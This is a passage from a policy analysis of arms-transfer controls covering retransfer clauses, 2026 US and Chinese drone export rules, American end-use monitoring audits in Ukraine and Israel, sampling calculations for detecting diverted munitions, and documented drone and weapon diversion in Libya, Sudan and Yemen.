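Retransfer clauses can work when the buyer values its reputation for keeping them. In 2022 Germany was giving Ukraine Gepard anti-aircraft tanks and wanted to send about 12,000 rounds of Swiss-made 35-millimetre ammunition for them. It had promised not to pass the ammunition on without consent, so it asked Switzerland for permission. Switzerland refused twice that year. Its War Materiel Act bars exports to countries involved in an international armed conflict, and its neutrality policy is to treat both sides alike. The Swiss government reasoned that it could not let Germany send what Switzerland was not allowed to send itself, which is close to the rule that section 3 sets for an American president. Switzerland also refused requests from Denmark and Spain.

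Germany complied with the clause even though it was physically able to send the ammunition to Ukraine. It both gives and receives promises of this kind, and publicly breaking one could have made its other suppliers doubt its other promises. The stakes were also fairly low, because Germany could look for ammunition elsewhere. Rheinmetall, the German parent company of the Swiss manufacturer, set up a production line in Germany and began delivering to Ukraine in 2023, so the clause only delayed the supply.

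The cost to the Swiss arms industry is harder to measure. Swiss exports of war materiel fell from 955 million francs in 2022 to 697 million in 2023, but a large order from Qatar had swelled the 2022 figure, so the refusal probably explains only part of the fall, if any. The new German production line is firmer evidence of a cost, since it was meant to end dependence on Swiss supply. Foreign customers also had reason to worry that Switzerland might block them from sharing ammunition with an ally in a future war.

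In December 2025 the Swiss parliament voted to loosen the act. The revision would make it easier to sell to a list of mostly Western countries, even if they are at war, and would generally let them pass Swiss arms on. Opponents set out to collect the 50,000 signatures needed within 100 days to force a referendum. Supporters of the revision said the old rules were driving customers away, which supports the argument that competition weakens sellers' conditions.

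### The American review of retransfer approvals

The United States is also making retransfer easier. On 6 February 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14383, *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026). The order calls the approval process for retransfers "onerous" and gave the secretary of state 60 days to submit a plan to reduce it while taking technology security into account. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, judged that the order put commercial aims ahead of strategic ones and that most of its instructions on oversight implied lighter regulation.

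The order kept enhanced end-use monitoring for some weapons. It called for clear criteria, within 90 days, on which weapons need it, and for a new group to coordinate monitoring by the three departments involved. DSCA issued a memorandum on monitoring criteria in May 2026, at about the time of that deadline. The administration does not appear to have published the retransfer plan, which was due in early April.

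Some retransfers were already fairly easy. State Department rules waive approval for many transfers among Australia, Britain and the United States. That waiver excludes items that the MTCR covers, so it is of little help to an ally that wants to pass on a large drone. Under DSCA guidance, one European government can also buy weapons for a named group of countries and distribute them under a blanket approval, if it provides assurances on use and retransfer.

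In November 2026 the State Department announced a broader change, a general licence that would approve certain transfers to trusted governments in advance, according to IANS's *US plans faster arms-export approvals, new license route for trusted partners* (2026). The department did not name the governments or the equipment, and a spokesman said none of the reforms would bypass statutory requirements. On 3 December a senior department official said he hoped to move ahead within about a month. The licence could cover less sensitive items and close partners such as South Korea, according to a Reuters report in Al Bayan's *أمريكا تتطلع للمضي قدماً في آلية لمنح التراخيص الدفاعية للشركاء* (2026).

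It is not yet clear whether the general licence will cover onward transfers as well as sales by American companies. If it does, section 3 will still require consent, but the government will have given it in advance for a whole class of transfers, without knowing which weapons will move or why. That would save time on routine exchanges between close allies, but officials would lose a chance to ask questions and learn where the weapons are going.

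### The drone rules of 2026

The Commerce Department has relaxed its rules on drones not designed as weapons. These rules matter for oversight because armies now fit commercial drones with explosives.

Before 2026, an American company needed a licence to export many drones with an endurance of at least 30 minutes to almost any country. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued a rule called *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports*. The rule removed this requirement for exports of commercial drones with an endurance of less than an hour to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. The agency expected the rule to reduce licence applications by about 30 a year.

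The August rule had a much wider effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) raised the threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes' endurance to three hours and dropped the test of whether a drone can fly in strong winds. Companies can now send most commercial drones below the threshold without a licence to anywhere except Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and the sanctioned regions of Ukraine.

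Controls on military users remain in place. Wilson Sonsini explains that a company must take extra care to rule out military customers and uses in any sale involving Burma, Cambodia, China, Iraq, Nicaragua or Venezuela. The August rule extended these checks to some less capable drones that they had not covered before. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026) adds that the agency kept stricter controls on drones with a range of 300 kilometres or more, and on those with certain lasers, thermal cameras or navigation systems. The agency wanted to prevent adversaries from buying cheap drones to remove the equipment.

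China's revised rules, which took effect on 18 November 2026, have the same three-hour threshold. Exporters need a licence for drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for at least three hours, as Chen (2026) reports in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*. They can use a simpler procedure for drones that can fly for between 30 minutes and three hours and cope with strong gusts, but they must still file information and obtain a certificate before each shipment. Other controlled items include autopilots designed for drones, certain engines, and radio equipment that lets one ground station control more than ten aircraft. The commerce ministry and the customs authority issued the rules jointly with the military's equipment department, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026).

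### Is autonomy a ground for control?

These drone rules depend on endurance, range, payload and equipment, which officials can check against a data sheet. None depends on whether a drone can select targets. A drone that maps farmland for four hours therefore needs a licence for most destinations, while a commercial drone that flies for 40 minutes may not, even if its buyer later adds software that finds and attacks vehicles. Arms export controls still cover a purpose-built loitering munition because it is a weapon, whether or not it has an autonomous mode.

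The Chinese rules include autonomous flight among the criteria for controlling the export of drones that can carry more than 80 litres of liquid for spraying, presumably because someone could use these drones to spread chemical or biological agents. The autopilots on the Chinese list fly the aircraft but do not choose targets.

The US Munitions List, which covers military equipment, includes flight-control systems that let drones operate as a swarm and, if armed, coordinate their targeting. This entry covers cooperation between aircraft, so it would not apply to a single munition that picks its own target.

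Autonomy can still affect individual export decisions. An official assessing a sale under the Arms Trade Treaty or the EU common position could ask whether the buyer's forces can use an autonomous mode lawfully, and recommend refusal if they cannot. The exporter could also approve the sale on condition that a crew member confirms every target. This would be an ordinary limit on use, and to enforce it the exporter would need to find out which mode the crew had selected before each attack.

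## What do inspections of sold weapons check, and how well have they worked?

Inspections after delivery mainly check that the buyer still has a weapon and stores it securely. The United States has the most extensive programme, and official auditors have examined it several times since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They found that inspectors in a war zone often could not do the required counts on time, and that the State Department kept few records of what it did about suspected violations. They learned much less about how many weapons were lost or diverted, because most audits tested whether officials had done the checks.

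### Golden Sentry

Golden Sentry is the Pentagon's programme for monitoring weapons that the US government itself sells or gives away. Its rules are in DSCA's *End Use Monitoring*, a chapter of the agency's manual on arms transfers. Military staff at the US embassy in the buyer's country do most of the monitoring. Local employees and contractors may help with routine checks, but only American citizens employed by the US government may carry out enhanced checks.

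Routine monitoring is the default for all equipment. Embassy staff look at American weapons when visiting a base for some other reason, and they must record at least one observation every quarter. This is a very light check, since a country may own thousands of American vehicles and rifles, but it sometimes reveals possible misuse. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes an official who noticed markings on American-supplied vehicles suggesting that the buyer had passed them to an unauthorised unit.

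Enhanced monitoring starts before the weapons arrive. Specialists from the US armed services inspect the depot where the buyer will store them. If a fence or lock falls short of the standard, the buyer must fix it or agree on a compensating measure before delivery. The service that supplies the weapons also sends their serial numbers to DSCA, which enters them in a central database.

Embassy staff normally have 90 days after delivery to count the weapons, and they repeat the count every year, according to the *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) by the DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog. They are supposed to see every item and compare its serial number with the database. They also use a checklist to review the depot's security. One official told GAO that he always looked at the seals on missile containers and, if he found a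 broken one, examined the missile for signs of tampering. Between counts, the buyer has to report any weapon it loses, fires or destroys.

DSCA staff also travel from Washington to grade the embassy and the buyer on a scale from outstanding to unsatisfactory. The embassy learns about 90 days ahead which weapons the visitors want to see, and by 15 days ahead it has confirmed with the buyer what they will look at on each site. Some notice is unavoidable because foreign inspectors need permission to enter a military base, but it gives a dishonest supply officer several weeks to replace missing weapons. Serial numbers make this harder, since a munition borrowed from another unit would have the wrong number. DSCA can also order a special inspection at short notice if intelligence or another source points to a violation.

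DSCA's *Conducting End Use Monitoring in a Hostile Environment* introduced different rules for war zones in December 2022, ten months into the war in Ukraine. American officials should count every weapon before it enters the war zone. After that, DSCA may let the buyer's forces count the weapons and report the results, which is called partner self-reporting. The database marks these weapons as "Observed by Partner Nation", so officials can at least distinguish them from weapons that an American has seen.

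### Blue Lantern and the German inspections

The State Department's Blue Lantern programme, rather than Golden Sentry, covers direct commercial sales, according to the Congressional Research Service. DSCA's manual allows the ambassador to assign Blue Lantern checks to the same military officers who run Golden Sentry. Checks can take place before the State Department grants a licence or after delivery. Officials typically try to establish whether the buyer is genuine, ordered the goods and still has them.

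Blue Lantern selects cases by risk. US law requires standards for identifying high-risk exports, and most licences never lead to a visit. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it means that the amount of checking can depend as much on how a weapon is sold as on what it is. For example, if a government bought 1,000 loitering munitions on the enhanced list through the Pentagon, American officials would be expected to count all of them every year, but buying the same munitions from the manufacturer might lead to one visit or none.

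Germany started inspecting exported weapons much later. Its government adopted plans for a trial in 2015, and officials made the first visit, to India, in 2017. Staff from the federal export control office travel to the buyer's country and, with help from the German embassy, check whether the weapons named in the end-use certificate are still there. The buyer must agree to possible inspections when it signs the certificate. If it later refuses to admit the inspectors, or they find a breach, it can generally expect no further export licences until it fixes the problem.

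The German programme has concentrated on small arms sold to state forces outside the EU, NATO and a few countries that Germany treats like NATO members. It has not focused on armed drones or loitering munitions. Inspectors visit only a few countries a year, so a buyer may wait many years for a visit. The programme probably works more as a deterrent than as a way to keep track of weapons. A buyer that wants more German rifles has some reason to keep the old ones, even if an inspection in any given year is unlikely.

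### Which drones get the closer checks?

In policy memorandum 26-79 of 13 May 2026, DSCA set out the criteria for enhanced monitoring that February's executive order had called for. The armed services, other departments and Congress can all ask for a weapon to go on the list, but a recommendation from a service now needs the signature of a general, an admiral or a senior civilian. DSCA and the State Department review it. The service must consider three kinds of harm that could follow if the weapon reached the wrong hands:

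- An adversary could learn critical information about the weapon's technology, and the United States could lose a military or intelligence advantage.
- The adversary could get hold of cryptography built into the weapon and compromise secure American communications.
- Saboteurs, insurgents or terrorists could use the weapon, because it is highly portable and easy to conceal. The memorandum gives shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles as an example.

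DSCA keeps the list of weapons on a restricted website, so the public cannot look up a particular drone. The DoD Inspector General published the list as it stood in 2023. It included the largest drones (Category I of the Missile Technology Control Regime) and one loitering munition, the Switchblade. The services have to review every weapon on the list once a year, so either could have been removed since.

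Under the new criteria, a large armed drone such as the Reaper would probably qualify because of its sensors and encrypted links, though it is too big to hide. The Switchblade, which is small enough for one soldier to carry, seems to fit the portability criterion almost perfectly. The munitions in the invented sale would too, if they are of similar size.

The hardest case is a large, cheap one-way drone with a commercial engine and no secret technology. It might meet none of the criteria, because an adversary would learn little from it and it is too bulky to conceal easily. It would then get only routine monitoring, even though an armed group could use it to hit a city hundreds of kilometres away.

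Autonomy is not one of the three criteria. It could count indirectly if the target recognition software were an American advantage worth protecting, but the worry would then be that a rival might copy the software. All three criteria concern weapons that leave the buyer's control, not what the buyer does with weapons it keeps. Officials can add conditions to an individual sale, such as electronic monitoring or keeping the weapon in American custody, and the buyer has to pay for them. A seller worried about an autonomous mode could add such conditions, but nothing in the memorandum requires it to.

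There is a reasonable argument for keeping the list of closely monitored items short. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Accountability of Lost or Destroyed Defense Articles* (2024) found that night vision devices made up 99.4 per cent of the closely monitored items that Ukraine reported lost or destroyed up to July 2023. The inspector general had already advised the Pentagon to reconsider whether many of these devices needed enhanced monitoring. Counting old night vision devices leaves embassy staff less time to count missiles. The drawback of a short list is that the weapons left off it get almost no systematic checks.

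### The overdue counts in Ukraine

Ukraine has been the hardest test of enhanced monitoring so far. The United States and its allies sent thousands of weapons that require it, including Javelin anti-tank missiles, Stinger anti-aircraft missiles and Switchblades, while the fighting kept American inspectors away from most of the country. The DoD Inspector General examined the period from February 2022 to June 2023, using the central database and two samples totaling 303 items. Its *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) covered the following year.

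| | 2 June 2023 | 31 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of closely monitored weapons | $1.699 billion | $2.61 billion |
| Value of those overdue for a count | $1.005 billion | About $200 million |
| Share overdue, by value | 59% | About 8% |
| Share overdue, by number of items | 60% | 12% |

The 2023 figures show that a billion dollars' worth of weapons were overdue, meaning that nobody had recorded a count of them within the time limit. The weapons were not necessarily missing, and could have been in a depot, on the front line or already fired. The inspector general did not investigate whether any had been diverted, because that was outside the scope of both evaluations. A senior Pentagon official objected to the first report's conclusions, saying the government could reasonably conclude that Ukraine was complying with its obligations. The inspector general said that a high overdue rate may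 raise the risk of theft or diversion. These positions are compatible, and neither is based on a measurement of how many weapons were diverted.

The war caused part of the backlog. The US embassy in Kyiv closed in February 2022, and American staff stopped inspecting. When they returned, they could safely visit only some areas, and in early 2023 one official was aiming for about two rounds of counting a month. Ukrainian forces had ten barcode scanners, which they kept at supply points behind the lines. Within days of reaching Ukraine, weapons often went to the front, where there was no safe way to count them.

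One sample in the first evaluation consisted of 174 items that had entered the database between October 2022 and February 2023. American staff had counted 27 per cent of them in a neighbouring country on the way into Ukraine, and another 9 per cent inside Ukraine. Ukrainian forces had counted 42 per cent, and nobody had counted the remaining 22 per cent.

The other sample, 129 reusable launch units for Javelins and Stingers that had entered the database before October 2022, was less encouraging. Missiles are used up when soldiers fire them, but most of these launch units should still have existed. By March 2023, 121 of them, or 94 per cent, had no recorded inventory count.

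Bad record-keeping made the backlog look larger than it was. Until late 2023 Ukraine mostly reported how many missiles it had fired without giving serial numbers, so thousands of fired missiles stayed in the database as active weapons and became overdue for a count. The database also miscalculated when the next count was due, and the inspector general found wrong dates for 42 per cent of the first sample. In March 2022 the US Army emailed DSCA a list of serial numbers for weapons it was sending to Ukraine, but DSCA staff overlooked the email and didn't enter the numbers until 14 months later.

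### How self-reporting reduced the backlog

The overdue rate fell so quickly mainly because Ukrainian forces began sending quarterly inventories by serial number. The DoD Inspector General found that these reports gave American staff information on thousands more weapons. The staff could update the entries for weapons that Ukraine still held and remove the entries for those it reported as fired, lost or destroyed. Better procedures at the supply hubs in Poland and earlier notice of serial numbers from the armed services also helped.

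This improved the records, but it relied heavily on reports from the force whose weapons the United States was monitoring. American officials had not necessarily seen the weapons that the database no longer listed as overdue. Removing a missile reported as fired also reduces the backlog, even if nobody can confirm the firing.

American staff checked Ukraine's reports against each other and against the database. They found 421 items that Ukraine had listed as lost, destroyed or expended and later listed as on hand. These look like honest wartime mistakes, and Ukraine deserves credit for correcting them in later reports, but they show that an entry of "expended" can be wrong. Because cross-checking relies on finding contradictions, it can't expose a false report that stays consistent from one quarter to the next.

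Some gaps remained in 2024. About two-thirds of the items still overdue for a count that April had entered Ukraine in 2022, and 91 per cent of those had never been counted. The inspector general judged that Ukrainian forces had probably fired many of them, or lost them in combat, before they kept records by serial number. That is plausible, but probably impossible to prove now for each missile. Of the weapons that other countries had passed on to Ukraine, 30 per cent had no inventory data. The State Department had approved these retransfers but did not always tell the officials responsible for counting the weapons.

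Loss reports need close review because a soldier who has sold a weapon has a reason to report it as lost. The DoD Inspector General found that reports giving the date of the loss took an average of 301 days to complete, about ten times as long as DSCA's manual allowed. By late November 2023, Ukraine had reported the loss or destruction of items worth $62.2 million. American officials were receiving the reports, but nobody was consistently checking them for diversion. The inspector general recommended that US European Command, which oversees American forces in the region, review them for signs that the enemy had captured weapons or that someone had broken the terms of the transfer. The command disagreed, arguing that this would change the programme and so needed DSCA's approval.

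### Monitoring in Israel

In Israel, by contrast, the share of closely monitored items covered by American records fell from 69 per cent before the Gaza war to 44 per cent in November 2024. As in Ukraine, the figures do not show how many weapons were diverted. They are also not directly comparable with the Ukrainian figures, because an item can have a record and still be overdue for its next count.

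The case is still a useful addition to Ukraine's. Israel is a long-standing customer with well-organised armed forces, yet nearly a third of the items were missing from the records even before the war began. Wartime pressure can explain only the decline after that. The case suggests that a monitoring system somewhat behind in peacetime may fall much further behind when deliveries speed up. Exporters should probably expect this, since buyers tend to want weapons most urgently when they are about to use them.

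### What happens after a suspected violation

Inspections are useful only if someone acts on the findings. Embassy staff and DSCA report suspected violations to the State Department, which is supposed to investigate them and decide whether to inform Congress. GAO studied this process between June 2024 and August 2025. Its auditors analysed DSCA's list of incidents, examined 12 of them closely, interviewed officials at ten embassies and visited five countries.

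In February 2025, DSCA was tracking 158 incidents, most of them from 2019 to 2024. It had marked 105 as closed and 53 as open, and the State Department had known about 23 of the open ones for more than three years. For 43 of the closed incidents, DSCA's list did not record what the department had concluded. Staff at one embassy told the auditors they had heard nothing, so they assumed the department had found no violation.

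Since 2019 the State Department has reported three violations to Congress. In one, a buyer failed to secure American equipment properly. The other two happened in the same country, where a hostile armed group was operating American-supplied vehicles. The department classed all three as not substantial, so none led to the ban on further sales that US law provides for.

The proportion of incidents reported, three out of 158 or about 2 per cent, is not a reliable measure of how many suspicions were true, because GAO found that the department could not show it had decided whether most of the others met the legal test for reporting. The department also could not confirm that it had told Congress about five apparently unauthorised transfers on the list. The law requires it to report a substantial violation that may have occurred, but officials said they usually waited until they had confirmed one.

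In April 2022 the department learned that an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile whose serial number was on the list. Officials could have used the number to trace the missile to its original recipient, but apparently did not try. The case was closed in 2024, although the responsible official told the auditors that he had not investigated it. Another official could not remember a 2020 report that a terrorist organisation had received an American military vehicle.

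The system worked better in some other cases. The department paused security assistance to one country after confirming an unauthorised transfer, and redirected millions of dollars it had planned to spend there. In another case, it confirmed that a buyer had moved American fighter jets to bases the United States had not approved.

US officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved in GAO's 12 selected incidents while those incidents were under investigation. GAO chose the incidents to illustrate different types of problem, so they do not represent all 158, and an open investigation does not prove wrongdoing. The department had documents on its findings for only two of the 12. It had confirmed a violation in one, and in the other it had decided there was none because the contract did not clearly limit how the buyer could use the aircraft. The stronger criticism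 is that officials who approved the new sales may not have known about the incidents. In one case, the United States was considering giving a country more of a weapon that the country had possibly tampered with, and the investigation was still unfinished after more than a year.

The number of incidents is also a poor measure of how many violations take place, because embassy staff decide what is worth reporting. Staff in four countries said that if they saw a problem such as the wrong lock on a depot, they might work with the buyer to fix it before reporting anything. A Pentagon official said that some staff might not report badly stored night vision devices, to avoid harming relations with the buyer. Twelve of the incidents were revealed by the press or social media, and buyers reported 15. Countries with a free press and an honest army may therefore appear on the list more often.

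The State Department accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, which included deadlines for investigations and written records of their results. DSCA's *Chapter 8 End Use Monitoring Administrative and Clarification Updates* (2026) closed several audit recommendations in August 2026 by clarifying the manual's wording without changing policy. It can't have settled GAO's six recommendations by itself, because they concern what the State Department does.

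### How many missing munitions would a sample find?

American rules require inspectors to count every closely monitored weapon, but many exporters could not afford this, and even American inspectors often fail to do it. An exporter could instead check a random sample. Suppose the seller in the invented sale picks 100 of the 1,000 serial numbers at random and asks the buyer to produce those munitions. Suppose also that 20 of the 1,000 have been stolen and the buyer cannot explain their absence.

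The inspectors miss the theft only if all 20 stolen munitions are among the 900 that they did not pick. The chance that the first one is among the 900 is 900 in 1,000. If it is, the chance for the next is 899 in 999, then 898 in 998, and so on. Multiplying the 20 fractions gives about a 12 per cent chance of missing the theft. So a sample of a tenth of the stock has about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one stolen munition.

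A smaller theft is much harder to detect. The same calculation gives a 41 per cent chance of detecting the theft if five munitions are missing, and a 10 per cent chance if only one is. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft of five, the inspectors would need to check about 450 munitions. If the five stay missing and the seller draws a fresh sample each year, the chance of detecting the theft rises to about 65 per cent after two visits and 79 per cent after three.

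Sampling is therefore quite good at finding large losses but poor at finding small ones. Whether this is good enough depends on the weapon. Most exporters would consider losing five rifles a minor matter, but five loitering munitions could be enough for an assassination or an attack on an airport.

The calculation also assumes that the buyer doesn't know in advance which serial numbers the inspectors will ask for. If the buyer receives the list two months ahead, as it might under the American timetable for visits from Washington, it has time to recover a stolen munition or prepare an excuse. To avoid this, the seller could announce the date of the visit early but draw the serial numbers only when its inspectors arrive at the depot.

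### When the buyer says it fired them

Sampling the depot's remaining stock does not show what happened to the 300 missing munitions, which the buyer's army logged as fired. The army could have fired only 280, and an officer could have sold the other 20 and logged them as fired.

The inspectors again pick 100 serial numbers from the original 1,000. On average, they will find 70 of these munitions on the shelves and 30 in the log. There is still an 88 per cent chance that the sample includes at least one of the 20 that the officer sold, but the log gives a date and place of firing for each of those, so the sample does not reveal the sale. A full count would not reveal it either, because all 1,000 munitions are either in the depot or in the log.

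The inspectors could instead check a sample of the log. If they picked 30 of the 300 firings at random and could establish whether each one had really happened, they would have about an 89 per cent chance of exposing at least one false entry. Evidence for each firing would be hard to find, because the munition has destroyed itself and may have landed in enemy territory. Possible evidence includes launch records from the control station, video, or fragments with a legible number. An exporter that wants to check the log would need to require the buyer, in the sale contract, to keep such evidence.

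American practice does not go this far. DSCA's manual requires embassy staff to verify that the buyer reports on time when it fires closely monitored missiles. This ensures that each missile has an entry, but not that the entry is true. Even this was difficult in Ukraine, where officials spent much of 2023 trying to work out which missiles had been fired in the first months of the war.

Reusable equipment is easier to monitor. One American official in Ukraine suggested that, until the fighting ended, it might be more useful to focus on reusable items. The DoD Inspector General notes that the November 2023 agreement with Ukraine's forces particularly emphasizes reporting lost Javelin and Stinger launch units by serial number. The seller in the invented sale could require the same reporting for the 20 control stations, but this would help only if a thief could not launch the munitions with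 other equipment.

### What a serial number leaves out

Inspectors who count weapons by serial number also miss software changes. If the buyer loads a version that adds civilian trucks to the target list, or that no longer requires a crew member to confirm an attack, the inspectors will still find all 700 munitions in storage and record them as accounted for.

Existing inspections may pick up some signs of this. Under DSCA's manual, staff are to report possible violations of transfer terms, and a broken seal on a container could prompt an inspector to look more closely. But armies also open containers for training and maintenance, so a broken seal proves very little. If the buyer can update the munitions through the control station shortly before launch, those in storage will not show any difference.

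To check the software, an inspector would have to read it from the munition, or at least obtain a reliable digital fingerprint of it, and compare this with a version the seller had approved. Checking the version number that the munition displays would not be enough, since altered software can display any number. Inspectors would also need the contractual right to connect their equipment to the buyer's weapons. Many armies would probably resist this, partly because the seller could use the same connection to learn their target lists or interfere with the munitions.

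## How have drones and their parts reached users they were not sold to?

Governments that buy armed drones sometimes send them to a side they support in somebody else's war. This is the best-documented way that complete drones reach conflicts their makers did not supply directly. Parts move more easily because traders can buy motors and microchips from ordinary distributors. Weapons also change hands when an enemy captures them or the government that received them collapses, and some manufacturers copy foreign designs. UN panels, human rights groups and journalists have investigated examples of each, although much of their evidence concerns vehicles, missiles and artillery rather than drones.

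### Chinese drones in Libya

The UN Security Council banned arms transfers to Libya in 2011. In April 2019 Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli, the capital and seat of the UN-recognised government. The UAE backed Haftar, Turkey backed the government, and both sent weapons.

Missiles hit Tripoli's southern suburbs on 19 and 20 April. UN investigators examined photographs of the debris and identified a Blue Arrow, a Chinese missile that had not appeared in Libya before. Only China, Kazakhstan and the UAE had it in service, according to The New Arab's *Libya missile strikes point to possible UAE role*. It is usually fired from the Wing Loong, a Chinese armed drone. The investigators were almost certain that neither China nor the manufacturer had supplied the missiles to Libya directly, and they asked China to help find out who had, according to the South China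 Morning Post's *Chinese-made missiles and drones used in Libya conflict, UN experts find*.

The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) held the UAE responsible for moving at least nine Wing Loong II drones from an air base in Libya to one in Egypt in February 2020. The panel called the Egyptian base a new operational base, which suggests that the UAE was relocating the drones rather than withdrawing them from the war.

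The terms of the Chinese sale are not public. The UAE may have promised to keep the drones at home, or China may have agreed to their use abroad. If China agreed, sending them to Libya broke the UN embargo but was not diversion. It is also unclear who flew them. The investigators considered both Haftar's forces and a third party acting on their behalf. If Emirati crews kept control, an ordinary ban on retransfer might not have covered the move, because the UAE would not have transferred the drones to anyone else.

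In January 2020 a strike on Tripoli's military academy killed 30 students. Libyan military engineers collected fragments and identified a Blue Arrow 7 missile fired by a drone. The engineers worked for one side in the war, but their finding is plausible because a month earlier Human Rights Watch had documented a piece of the same type of missile from a Wing Loong II strike.

The panel judged the arms embargo "totally ineffective". The UAE gave it no detailed answers about supply chains.

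### Turkish drones and the Kargu-2

Turkey broke the arms embargo on Libya by supplying Tripoli's forces with Bayraktar TB2 drones. This was not diversion in the usual sense, because Turkey was the exporter and meant those forces to have the drones. Turkey also protected some of its arms shipments. In June 2020, three Turkish frigates stopped a European naval mission from inspecting a cargo ship bound for Libya. End-use controls restrain buyers, so they don't help when the exporting government itself wants the weapons in the war.

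Turkey also sent the Kargu-2, a small loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. It became famous in 2021 as possibly the first autonomous weapon to attack people. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said the attack, if confirmed, would probably be the first known time an autonomous weapon based on machine learning was used to kill. The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) also reported only that the drone may have acted on its own.

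The coverage is based on a few sentences in the panel's report that describe the Tripoli government's offensive of spring 2020. The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets" without needing a data link to an operator.

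The report establishes that Turkey sent Kargu-2s to Libya, since it lists the transfer separately and names Turkey as responsible. It also shows that the panel considered the Kargu-2 an autonomous weapon and believed its users had programmed it to attack without a data link to an operator.

The 2021 UN Panel of Experts report on Libya does not identify any particular attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, or give a date, place or victim for one. Because the key sentence attributes the attacks to drones "or" autonomous weapons, it could be true even if piloted drones carried out most of them. The phrase "remotely engaged" is also ambiguous, since it could describe an operator guiding the munition by radio.

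The report also does not say that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. Its next paragraph mentions significant casualties, apparently among Haftar's air defence units, but attributes them to drones and autonomous weapons working together. The panel based this part of its report on confidential military sources, UN reporting, think-tank publications, social media and its own analysis. Apart from the confidential sources, these would probably not show which mode an operator had selected.

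The Kargu-2 could still count as an autonomous weapon under the UN chair's reading, even if its crews in Libya chose every target themselves.

The panel recorded two other loitering munitions in Libya without naming a supplier. One was the Harpy, an Israeli design that homes in on radar signals by itself. The other was a Polish-made Warmate, and the panel could not identify its user either.

### Sudan's foreign weapons

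Sudan's army has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. A UN arms embargo covers the western region of Darfur. Amnesty International's *Advanced Chinese Weaponry Provided by UAE Identified in Breach of Arms Embargo* (2025) identified two weapons made by Norinco, a Chinese state-owned company, in photos and videos of the aftermath of RSF attacks. One was the GB50A, a guided bomb that drones can drop, which nobody had documented in use in any conflict before. The other was the AH-4, a 155-millimetre howitzer.

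Amnesty International concluded, largely by elimination, that the UAE had almost certainly supplied the Chinese weapons to Sudan's paramilitaries. The UAE was the only country that had imported the howitzer from China, under a 2019 deal recorded by SIPRI, according to eNCA's *Amnesty says UAE supplying Sudan paramilitaries with Chinese weapons*. This is fairly strong evidence, but it depends on SIPRI having known of every buyer. The same reasoning would be much weaker for a drone with a dozen customers, such as the TB2.

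The UAE called the claims baseless and denied supplying weapons to either side, according to the China Global South Project's *UAE Denies Supplying Chinese Weapons to Sudan Paramilitaries* (2025). Here too, it is not publicly known what the UAE had promised China. Middle East Eye's *UAE sent Chinese weapons to Sudan despite embargo* reports that Amnesty called on China to suspend arms sales to the UAE, citing China's obligations under the Arms Trade Treaty.

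Amnesty's findings did not cover the long-range drones that the RSF was then using to attack army-held cities, as The New Arab's *Amnesty says UAE supplying Sudan paramilitaries with Chinese weapons* points out. So the findings are good evidence about a munition and a gun, but not about how the RSF obtained its drones.

A UN fact-finding mission examined foreign support for both sides in Sudan's war in September 2026. It said that foreign weapons, technology, fighters and supply networks were helping them strike distant civilian areas with drones, according to Reuters' *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes* (2026). Drone strikes killed more than 1,000 people in the first five months of 2026. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that both sides' drone operations had seriously violated the laws of war, according to a rights group's summary in allAfrica's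 *Sudan* (2026).

The National's *UN report finds Sudanese Armed Forces used foreign-supplied drones in attacks* (2026) stresses that Sudan's army had also relied on foreign suppliers since the war began in 2023. The National is an Emirati newspaper and had some reason to emphasise this half of the findings. If an exporter sold drones directly to the army, however, their use in attacks on civilians would be misuse rather than diversion.

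The UAE rejected the mission's report and said it had supplied no arms (Ata, 2026, *UAE calls for immediate ceasefire and civilian-led process in Sudan*). In October, Britain called for a separate report by UN experts on Darfur to be published so that it could go to the Security Council's sanctions committee. An adviser to Sudan's ruling council replied that Britain was still licensing military exports to a country accused of backing the RSF. The Sudanese state news agency published his remarks, and allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) carries them under a headline that names the UAE.

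### American vehicles in Yemen

Evidence of a broken promise is clearer in Yemen, although it concerns vehicles and missiles rather than drones. From 2015, Saudi Arabia and the UAE led a coalition that included local militias against the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement. Shephard Media notes that both countries had bought American equipment under the usual ban on unauthorised transfer.

*US Arms* (Elbagir, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2019), a CNN investigation, reported that the coalition had passed American weapons to hardline militias, including fighters linked to al-Qaeda. According to The Independent, the weapons included anti-tank missiles and mine-resistant armoured vehicles. Middle East Eye explains that CNN traced heavy equipment through serial numbers and footage.

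The transfers seem to have been deliberate. According to CNN's findings, quoted by Roque (2019), the two governments gave the weapons to militias and tribes to win their loyalty. The US Treasury had designated the leader of one of the militias as a terrorist in 2017.

Some of the weapons then changed hands again. The Houthis, whom the coalition was fighting, captured equipment that other groups had abandoned, and groups also sold some of it on. At least one armoured vehicle in Houthi hands had originally gone to the UAE in 2014, according to The New Arab's *Saudis, Emiratis 'arming al-Qaeda in Yemen with US weapons'*. A government that arms a militia has little control over who gets the weapons next.

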